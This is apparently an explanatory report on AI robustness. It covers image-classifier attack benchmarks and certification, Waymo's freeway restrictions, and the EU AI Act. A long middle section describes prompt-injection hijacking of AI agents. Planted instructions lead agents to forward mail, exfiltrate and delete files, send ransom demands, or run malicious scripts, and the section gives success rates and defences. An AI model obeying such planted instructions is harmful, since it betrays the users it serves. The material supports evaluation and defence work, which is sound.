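| Swin-L, robust training (top entry) | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The standard ResNet-50 fails on every picture. Random changes of the same size are far less harmful, so this result matters mainly when someone is trying to make the model fail. The best robust accuracy has risen by more than 20 percentage points since the 2020 models, but the top entry still fails on two pictures in five. It leads the runner-up by 0.12 points, or six of the 5,000 test pictures.

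A model's score can fall without any change to the model when someone invents a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a robust accuracy of 62.12% for one ImageNet model that the leaderboard now lists at 58.92%. The leaderboard records the lowest figure that anyone has reliably found, so a later attack probably fooled the model on about another 3% of the pictures. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

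Some researchers dispute whether the test is realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255, the limit for CIFAR-10, alters pictures so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. It also reports that the attack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. The point about detectors is fair for attackers who don't know about the detector, but one who does can look for changes that fool both the detector and the classifier. Croce and colleagues consider robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their test doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

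### Training on altered pictures

Most of the robust models on the leaderboard come from some form of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training. The usual procedure is:

1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. For each picture, calculate how a slight change in each colour value would affect the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.
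3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels, and go on to the next batch.

Steps 2 to 5 are an attack called projected gradient descent. The developer has to run it afresh for every batch because the changes that fooled yesterday's parameters may not fool today's. In symbols, the procedure looks for the parameters θ that give

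minimum over θ of the average over pictures of [maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

where y is the correct label. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies ImageNet models trained with three rounds of the attack at 4/255. Each update of such a model needs about four times the computing of ordinary training, three parts for the attack and one for the update itself.

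Robust training also tends to lower ordinary accuracy. In the table above, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard ones of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, so a buyer who reads that a robust model has 78% ordinary accuracy can't tell how much accuracy was lost in making it robust.

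Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues in support of the view that it is. Roughly, the argument is that a standard model will use the features that give it the highest accuracy, even if they are easy to attack. For example, the shape of a bird's beak might identify the species 90% of the time, while thousands of faint texture patterns, each barely better than a coin toss, together identify it 99% of the time. A standard model will use the textures. But an attacker can reverse all of them with changes too small to notice, so a robust model has to rely on the beak, which limits its accuracy to 90%.

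The reasoning holds for data of that kind, but it's not clear how closely photographs resemble it. People recognise objects well without being fooled by such changes, which suggests that reliable features exist for a model to learn, if it can. Bunzel cites a 2022 argument that accuracy and robustness can be reconciled under a better definition of robustness.

Experiments show mixed effects of adversarial training on ordinary accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) found that mild adversarial training, with a limit of 0.5/255, improved the ordinary accuracy of transformers, a newer type of network, but lowered that of older convolutional networks. At the full limit of 4/255, transformers lose accuracy too. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports ordinary accuracies of 80.4% to 82.7% for three transformers with standard training, and the robust versions on the leaderboard are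 about 8 to 9 points lower.

The mixture in the table avoids some of the loss in ordinary accuracy by combining a standard model with a robust one. It has the highest ordinary accuracy of any robust entry, and its robust accuracy is about one point below the leader's. Nearly every robust model so far has lost some ordinary accuracy, but the loss has been shrinking, and nobody has shown that it is inevitable for photographs. Whether robustness is worth the loss depends on the use. An app that sorts holiday photos has few attackers, so it would gain little from a robust model that gets eight fewer answers right in every hundred.

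Adversarial training doesn't reliably help with the other two tests. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest fog, Croce and colleagues' standard model gets 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones get between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 when averaged over all types of corruption. But on the ImageNet-C leaderboard, an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 gets 36.1% right, below the standard ResNet-50's 39.5%. When Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model on their new CIFAR-10 pictures, its accuracy fell almost exactly as much as the trend line for other models predicted.

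### Certificates

A better attack can lower a measured robust accuracy at any time. It can't overturn a mathematical proof that no change within some distance will alter the model's answer. Randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee in 2019, provides such proofs for almost any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
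2. Classify every copy, and give the most common class as the answer.
3. Use the counts to estimate p_A, the probability of the most common class, and p_B, the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the certified radius:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

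The formula works because a small shift of the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Shifting the picture by a distance d can't lower the top class's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) or raise the runner-up's above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). In the example, both limits reach 50% at d = 0.64, so the top class stays ahead at any shorter distance.

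The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. RobustBench's main test uses a different limit. If the changes are spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a distance of 0.64 allows each value to change by only 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 255, a tenth of what RobustBench allows. The same distance allows a single value to change by 64% of the full range if all the others stay the same.

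The certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, which may need thousands of classifications per picture, and not to the original model. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the tester chooses in advance, because the probabilities are estimated from a sample.

The certificate also doesn't cover changes beyond the radius. Fog or a slight camera movement can easily exceed it, changing many values by far more than 0.4. More noise in step 1 would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so the probabilities change.

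Croce and colleagues point out that attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified methods give a lower bound that is often much too pessimistic. Testers who apply both to the same model, with the same limit on how much a picture may be changed, can therefore find a range that contains the true figure.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers, in general terms, how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a 2021 technical report, sorts the methods into statistical (such as measuring accuracy on altered data), formal (proving a property) and empirical (such as field trials). The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, and ISO and IEC have been working on a third about statistical methods. A developer who follows the series still has to decide which changes matter for the product and how large they may be.

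### Construction zones on the freeway

Incidents involving Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, show what can happen when conditions in use differ from those in testing. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted the company's cars after several drove into a freeway construction closure. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV had found repeated incidents of this kind, and that a widely shared video showed another car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them.

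On November 11, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, its second freeway pause of the year. The company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By November 30, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

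Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The statistics are consistent with the restriction because Waymo's figure measures how often people get hurt overall, while the DMV was concerned with what the cars did at freeway closures. A car that drives into a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, however dangerous the manoeuvre was. The comparison is also an average over all kinds of driving, so a rare situation hardly affects it. If a car met a freeway closure once in every 100,000 miles, 270 million miles would include only 2,700 closures.

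A robotaxi combines cameras with other sensors and has to plan a route as well as recognise objects, so a better score on ImageNet-C might not have prevented any of this. But Waymo's tests, like ImageNet-C, can cover only a finite list of situations.

Construction zones were almost certainly on Waymo's list, since they are a familiar hazard on city streets and freeways. But listing a condition doesn't cover every form it can take. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a model on one type of blur was not enough to prepare it for others. Road closures vary at least as much as blur does, with different cones, signs, lighting and lane layouts, and sometimes a police car instead of cones or signs.

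A fixed list of test conditions is most informative when a model fails. The standard ResNet-50 lost 37 points on ImageNet-C, which is a serious failure however the model performs under unlisted conditions. A good score is evidence about unlisted conditions only as far as they resemble the listed ones, and nobody can measure that resemblance for a condition nobody has thought of. Guessing can be very misleading. For example, models trained to withstand the worst small changes did far worse in fog than a model with no such training.

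Testers can get some idea of how far a good score carries over by withholding some corruptions from developers. If a model tuned on some corruptions does equally well on others that its developer has never seen, it is more likely to cope with further ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich made this easier by designing an extra corruption for each of their four groups, and later lists serve the same purpose for models finished before those lists came out. Even then, the new corruptions come from researchers with similar ideas about what can go wrong with a picture. Deliberate attackers, including those who plant instructions for AI agents, have a strong incentive to look for something those researchers didn't consider.

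The DMV limited where the cars may drive instead of waiting for a better test. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo has continued to give rides on city streets, more than half a million a week as of mid-November.

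## Security of AI agents against planted instructions

In January 2025, NIST published an experiment in which testers tried to take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it read. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The testers then developed new attacks for the agent's model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time against the same, unchanged agent.

Security researchers call attacks that use planted instructions agent hijacking. The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies them as indirect prompt injection. It lists them separately from direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and from evasion attacks, such as altered pictures that fool an image classifier.

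### Instructions and data in one text

When an office worker asks an agent to summarise her inbox, the agent's software combines the developer's standing instructions, her request and the emails into one text for the language model. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to obey some parts over others, but this is learned behaviour that no fixed rule enforces. If an email contains an instruction to forward last month's messages to an outside address, the model receives it in the same form as the worker's request.

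The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran the experiment. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes hijacking as the latest form of an old problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. Older software has a fairly good remedy, in which a program sends a database its command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the database never runs the name as a command. Current language models have no equivalent way to keep instructions and data apart.

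Telling an agent to ignore every instruction in the data it reads wouldn't work, because people often want it to follow some of them. For example, a programmer may ask it to install a tool by following the tool's manual. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a benchmark called AgentDyn, which includes helpful instructions from third parties and so can show when a defence blocks too much.

### What counts as a hijack

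CAISI ran its tests in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace built by researchers at ETH Zurich. The original version, which *AgentDojo* (2024) describes, had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. It has four settings: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Banking, Travel and Slack, a messaging service. A test runs as follows:

1. The tester gives the agent a legitimate user task, such as summarising unread emails.
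2. While doing it, the agent reads an email or file that contains the attack. The attack asks for a different job, called the injection task.
3. When the agent has finished, a program inspects the simulated environment to see, for example, whether an email went out or money moved.
4. If the agent completed the injection task, the run counts as a hijack.

The attack success rate is the share of hijacking attempts that succeed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that fixed checks of this kind avoid relying on a language model's unreliable judgment of the result. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) applies AgentDojo's checks, which also cover the agent's tool calls, to 13 models under the same rules.

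A fixed check is consistent, but it doesn't show why an attack failed. The agent may have recognised the attack, or it may have tried to obey and failed to complete the task. To help distinguish these cases, AgentDojo also runs each injection task as an ordinary user request. If an agent completes a task only 40% of the time when its user asks for it, a 30% attack success rate suggests that it tried to obey in well over 30% of the attacks. A more capable model can also have a higher attack success rate without being more likely to obey planted instructions, because it completes more of the tasks it attempts.

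CAISI tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI fixed bugs in the test scenarios and added three new kinds of injection task: running a program from an untrusted address, sending out the user's data in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often followed all three kinds of instruction.

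### New attacks on the same model

CAISI developed the new attacks with red teamers, people who play the attacker, from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They developed the attacks on a random selection of Workspace tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so the 81% isn't just the result of overfitting. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

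A test against known attacks gives only a lower bound on vulnerability. If vulnerability means the success rate of the best possible attack, then:

Vulnerability = highest success rate among all possible attacks ≥ highest success rate among the attacks tested

Adding attacks to the test can raise the figure on the right but never lower it. In CAISI's case, the old attacks showed that the agent's vulnerability was at least 11%, and the new ones showed that it was at least 81%. Both statements are true, but anyone who had taken 11% as an estimate would have been badly wrong. RobustBench's scores for image classifiers have the same limitation.

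(The bound applies to the conditions of the test. A company whose agent reads only its own staff's files might suffer far fewer hijacks than 81%, because attackers would struggle to get anything in front of it.)

How secure an agent appears in a test depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, though some far more often than others, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round, so a test made of attacks that beat less robust models will overstate the security of a robust one.

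Selecting attacks can also raise the measured success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. A little over 60,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and the attacks in it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The contest figure includes every low-effort attempt, while the benchmark was designed to be challenging.

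### Repeated attempts

Most tests give each attack one try. A real attacker can often send another email. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the earlier formula for n runs without a failure gives:

Chance of at least one hijack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 25 independent attack attempts has a 5% chance of success, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95²⁵ = 0.28, so the attacker has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

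| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula implies. CAISI tried five injection tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. The formula gives almost 100%.

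The likely reason is that an average hides differences between tasks. Suppose the five success rates were 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 attempts the first four would be at or very near 100% and the last would still be at zero, for an average of 80%. (These rates are invented, but they show how both of CAISI's figures could be right.)

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for a later Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

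So for an attacker who only repeats the same attack, the formula gives the worst case for a given average. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula implies. Repetition also works across many victims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 notes that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each email has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%.

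### What the average leaves out

The mildest of CAISI's five tasks was to send a harmless email to an untrusted address. In the most elaborate, the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand.

A plain average gives each of these attacks the same weight. Suppose one agent falls for the harmless email 90% of the time and for a malicious program 10% of the time, and another agent does the reverse. Both average 50%, but the second agent is much more dangerous to use.

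CAISI found that attacks meant to make an agent run a malicious script had a high success rate and were highly damaging, since the script can enable other attacks on the user's computer. Data theft attacks succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing them for that reason. All-or-nothing scoring may also understate the danger of long tasks. An agent that sent out the five files but omitted the ransom note would presumably be counted as resisting the attack, even though it had done most of the damage.

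### Figures from 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs hijacking contests. The benchmark has about 1,800 attacks selected from those contests, covering coding, software tool use, and computer use, where the agent operates a screen as a person would. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

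| Model | Hijacked within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The two OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from Anthropic's. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so small differences in the table mean little. Most of the other models in Anthropic's comparison had figures between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card.

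Anthropic leaves out the models that contestants targeted, because models usually do worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that every Claude model in the table was tested on attacks that people wrote for other models.

The setting in which an agent is most vulnerable also varies with the model and the attack. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding setting, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%. In September, an automated attacker hijacked Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of coding attempts and 0.07% of attempts on a graphical interface. Yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, the same model did worse on graphical interfaces than in coding. A buyer can't safely assume that a good score in one setting carries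 over to another, or that the setting that is safer against one attacker will be safer against a different one.

None of these rates is the probability of a break-in at a particular company. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which measure attempts inside OpenAI's test environments. The system cards also don't report how often real agents encounter planted instructions.

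### When the attacker improves

The automated attacker was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks by trial and error. In 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reports results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each and without its special safeguards against injection:

| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts that worked | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that worked | Scenarios broken |
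|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of attempts by an earlier attacker but only 9% by a stronger one, with nothing else changed. It looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and less safe against the stronger one.

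Anthropic fairly calls this test deliberately permissive. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used to score it, whereas CAISI's red team kept some tasks back. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and they risk detection if they try 200 times. An ordinary criminal would therefore probably achieve far less than 90.93%. But the earlier attacker had the same advantages and reached only 2.68%, so the permissive rules can't explain the difference.

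The sepsis model's accuracy also changed when nobody had modified it, because different patients arrived. Unlike patients, attackers deliberately look for whatever the last round of testing missed. Their tools are also improving. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though with safeguards off, no active defenders and extra starting access.

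### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. OpenAI does this with adversarial training, which researchers also use on image classifiers. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generates attacks, and the model learns to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

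The improvement is real, but the second figure probably makes Astra look more secure than it is. GPT-Red generated both the attacks in those tests and the ones Astra trained on, so the two sets may be similar. For Gray Swan's attacks, 8.5% over 15 attempts is equivalent to about 0.6% per attempt if attempts are independent, nearly three times the second figure.

Training agents on more attacks doesn't always make them more secure. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a case in which training on a larger collection of attacks left agents easier to hijack, apparently because many of the attacks were versions of the same one. Training can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions, such as those in a manual its user asked it to follow.

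Anthropic uses filters that work outside the model. Probes check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and in some products a classifier also blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take. The probes reduced the success rate of the stronger version of Shade against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but it still broke all 40 scenarios at least once in 200 tries. The probes would help a great deal against an attacker who gets one chance, but much less against one who can keep trying unnoticed.

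In a test of agents that use a web browser, the combination of probes and classifier stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 across 110 scenarios. Professional red teamers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer defences. By the rule of three, zero failures in 110 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.7% on similar scenarios.

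The main drawback of a filter is false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but also flags 0.5% of clean documents. It will raise about 50 false alarms for every attack it catches. Each one interrupts somebody's work, so a company may loosen the filter or switch it off.

A safeguard against one danger can also make a product more exposed to another, as happened with Anthropic's separate classifier for misuse in cyberattacks. The classifier screens for suspicious requests and hands them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to the older model, and every successful hijack came from one of those. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack, though these may have been easier cases, since the classifier had removed whatever looked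 most like an attack.

### Limiting what the agent can do

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If so, it makes sense to build systems that stay fairly safe even after an attack has fooled the model. Anthropic observes that an agent is exposed if it can both read private data and take action for the user. A designer can restrict either ability, and the office worker's agent shows what that costs:

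| Limit | Harm it prevents | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read email but not send it | Forwarding private messages | Automatic replies |
| Programs run without internet access | Downloading a malicious script | Installing useful software |
| Payments go only to saved payees | Transfers to an attacker's account | Paying a new supplier |
| A person approves every outgoing message | Most unwanted emails, if the person reads them | Time, and much of the point of having an agent |

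These limits hold however cleverly the attacker writes. If the software gives the agent no way to send email, no planted instruction can make it send one. That is a much stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate, but it covers only the forbidden action. The agent could still include an attacker's false claims in its summary of the inbox.

Approval rules help most when the model often makes harmful mistakes without them. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop and ask the user, and tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The test covered harmful mistakes in general, so it isn't a direct measure of hijacking. The policy is itself an instruction to the model, so a hijacked agent might ignore it. An approval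 step built into the payment software would be harder to get around.

A more ambitious design separates planning from reading. In CaMeL, one model writes the plan from the user's request alone, before the system reads anything untrusted. A second model reads the emails and web pages but can't use tools, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a version for groups of agents that pass work to each other. On one benchmark, no attack succeeded against this version. On another, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than they did with separate safeguards on each agent.

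Losing about 32 tasks in every 1,000 seems acceptable for an agent that handles bank transfers, but hardly justified for one that only looks up restaurant opening hours. The loss is probably larger when the agent can't plan ahead, for example because its next step depends on what an email says.

### The lack of a standard test

The US government is still working out how to measure agent security. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for information on measuring and improving it (Federal Register, 2026). A month earlier, NIST had released a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which gives guidance on securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. The draft is intended to help organisations decide which risks to tackle first.

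Anyone who writes a standard test, including the drafters of a European standard on AI cybersecurity, has to choose between using a fixed set of attacks and requiring skilled people to attack each new system for a set number of hours. A fixed set gives comparable scores, but developers can train against it and attackers will switch to new methods. Testing by skilled people would stay relevant for longer, but the results would depend on who did the attacking.

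## How the EU AI Act turns the properties into legal duties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, but it doesn't set a minimum score for any of them. Companies that sell such systems will have to work out most of the details themselves, with help from European standards that are still unfinished.

The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk because they could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These can include systems that help the police or rank employees for promotion, but not ordinary spam filters. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such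 as policing and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has published guides to complying with Article 15. One of their examples is a system that estimates whether a report made to the police is false. A mistake could mean that officers don't help a real victim.

### The five paragraphs

**Paragraph 1** requires a system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life cycle. According to recital 74, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The requirement can therefore become stricter without a change to the law. For example, if rival suppliers halve their error rates between 2028 and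 2031, a level of accuracy that was appropriate in 2028 may no longer be appropriate in 2031.

**Paragraph 2** requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", together with bodies that specialise in measurement. Companies can't breach this paragraph because the duty falls only on the Commission.

**Paragraph 3** requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Providers choose the metrics, so two of them could declare figures that a police force can't compare. Article 13 adds that the instructions must also cover robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect any of the three. For the police system, those circumstances might include reports written through an interpreter.

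**Paragraph 4** requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Read literally, this is stricter than "appropriate", since almost any system could have one more backup. Providers may use backups or a fail-safe plan, which stops the system safely when something goes wrong. Backups help when a server breaks down, but two copies of the same model will misjudge the same report in the same way. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

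**Paragraph 5** requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It names five problems that technical measures should address where appropriate:

| Problem | What it could look like for the police system |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone files hundreds of invented reports so that they end up in the training data. |
| Model poisoning | Someone tampers with a ready-made language model that the provider builds on. |
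| Adversarial examples | A fraudster words a false report so that it gets a low score. |
| Confidentiality attacks | Someone uses the system's outputs to recover details of other people's reports. |
| Model flaws | A fraudster discovers that the system ignores everything after the first 500 words. |

The paragraph refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it is less clear whether a provider must also guard against an officer who abuses their permission to add training data.

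### Whether "consistently" covers reliability

Article 15 doesn't mention reliability. The nearest it comes is the requirement to perform consistently, which can mean two different things.

If the police system gets 90% of reports right every month for two years, its accuracy has been consistent over its life cycle. But it could still give different answers to the same report, judging a victim's account false one day and true the next, just as the AI agents succeeded on a task in one run and failed in another.

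The Spanish guides mostly take consistency to mean that performance shouldn't get worse over time, so a provider could follow AESIA's robustness guide closely without ever running the same report twice. That guide lists reliability as one of several properties that make up robustness, but notes that an international standard on AI quality is often read the other way round, with robustness as a part of reliability.

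"Consistently" clearly covers a decline over the years, but it only arguably covers variation from run to run. Paragraph 4 might fill this gap, because it covers "inconsistencies that may occur within the system", which would seem to include giving different answers to the same report. A lawyer could argue for this reading, but it is not settled.

### Who decides what is appropriate

The provider decides first. It has to choose metrics and levels that suit the system's purpose and risks, and be ready to defend them. It can get help from harmonised standards, which turn the legal requirements into technical specifications. The European Commission describes how they come about:

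1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations. For the AI Act it asked for standards in ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate items.
2. A joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society, and Commission officials attend as observers.
3. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act.
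4. If it fits, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to assume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the Act, points out that following a standard is voluntary. But a provider that doesn't follow it has to show in another way that its system meets the requirements.

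The standards may not contain numbers either. ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the Greek standards body's entry for the draft standard prEN 18228, states that providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The police system's supplier would have to write down a limit on how many genuine reports the system may wrongly label as false, and show that the system stays within it.

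A separate draft on quality management, prEN 18286, makes providers identify every legal requirement that applies to each system and choose how to comply with it, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Both drafts regulate a company's decision process much more than the decision itself.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The cybersecurity standard is the furthest along of the standards for Article 15's three properties. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gives its planned publication date as January 12, 2027 and lists the draft as not yet harmonised, so following it does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

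The draft supports paragraph 5 of Article 15 and takes the provider through these steps:

1. Describe the circumstances, including what the system is for, where it runs and which parts need protection.
2. Identify vulnerabilities that are specific to AI.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Work out which of the resulting risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
5. Choose measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack.
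6. Test the system.
7. Document all of this, including what users need to know.

The five verbs in step 5 come from Article 15. For data poisoning, they might mean that the police system's provider restricts who can add training reports (prevent) and looks for sudden batches of similar ones (detect). If it found such a batch, it could halt the next update (respond) and retrain without it (resolve). It could also limit how much any one source contributes to the training data, so that a poisoned batch it missed would do less harm (control).

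The testing clauses cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, theft of confidential information and exploitation of the model, as well as red-team tests that combine several methods. For adversarial testing, separate clauses cover identifying relevant attacks, designing the test and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. Stating the attacker's assumed knowledge is important because an attack success rate can rise from a few per cent to more than 90% when the attacker improves.

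The clause on acceptance criteria is unlikely to set limits for particular kinds of system, because it is short and shares a page with two other testing clauses and the start of the documentation chapter. The draft does state that it will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. It also states that nobody can eliminate every risk, and a provider may replace techniques that are "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies the alternative in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible given how immature some defences are, but it relies on providers to justify their own exceptions.

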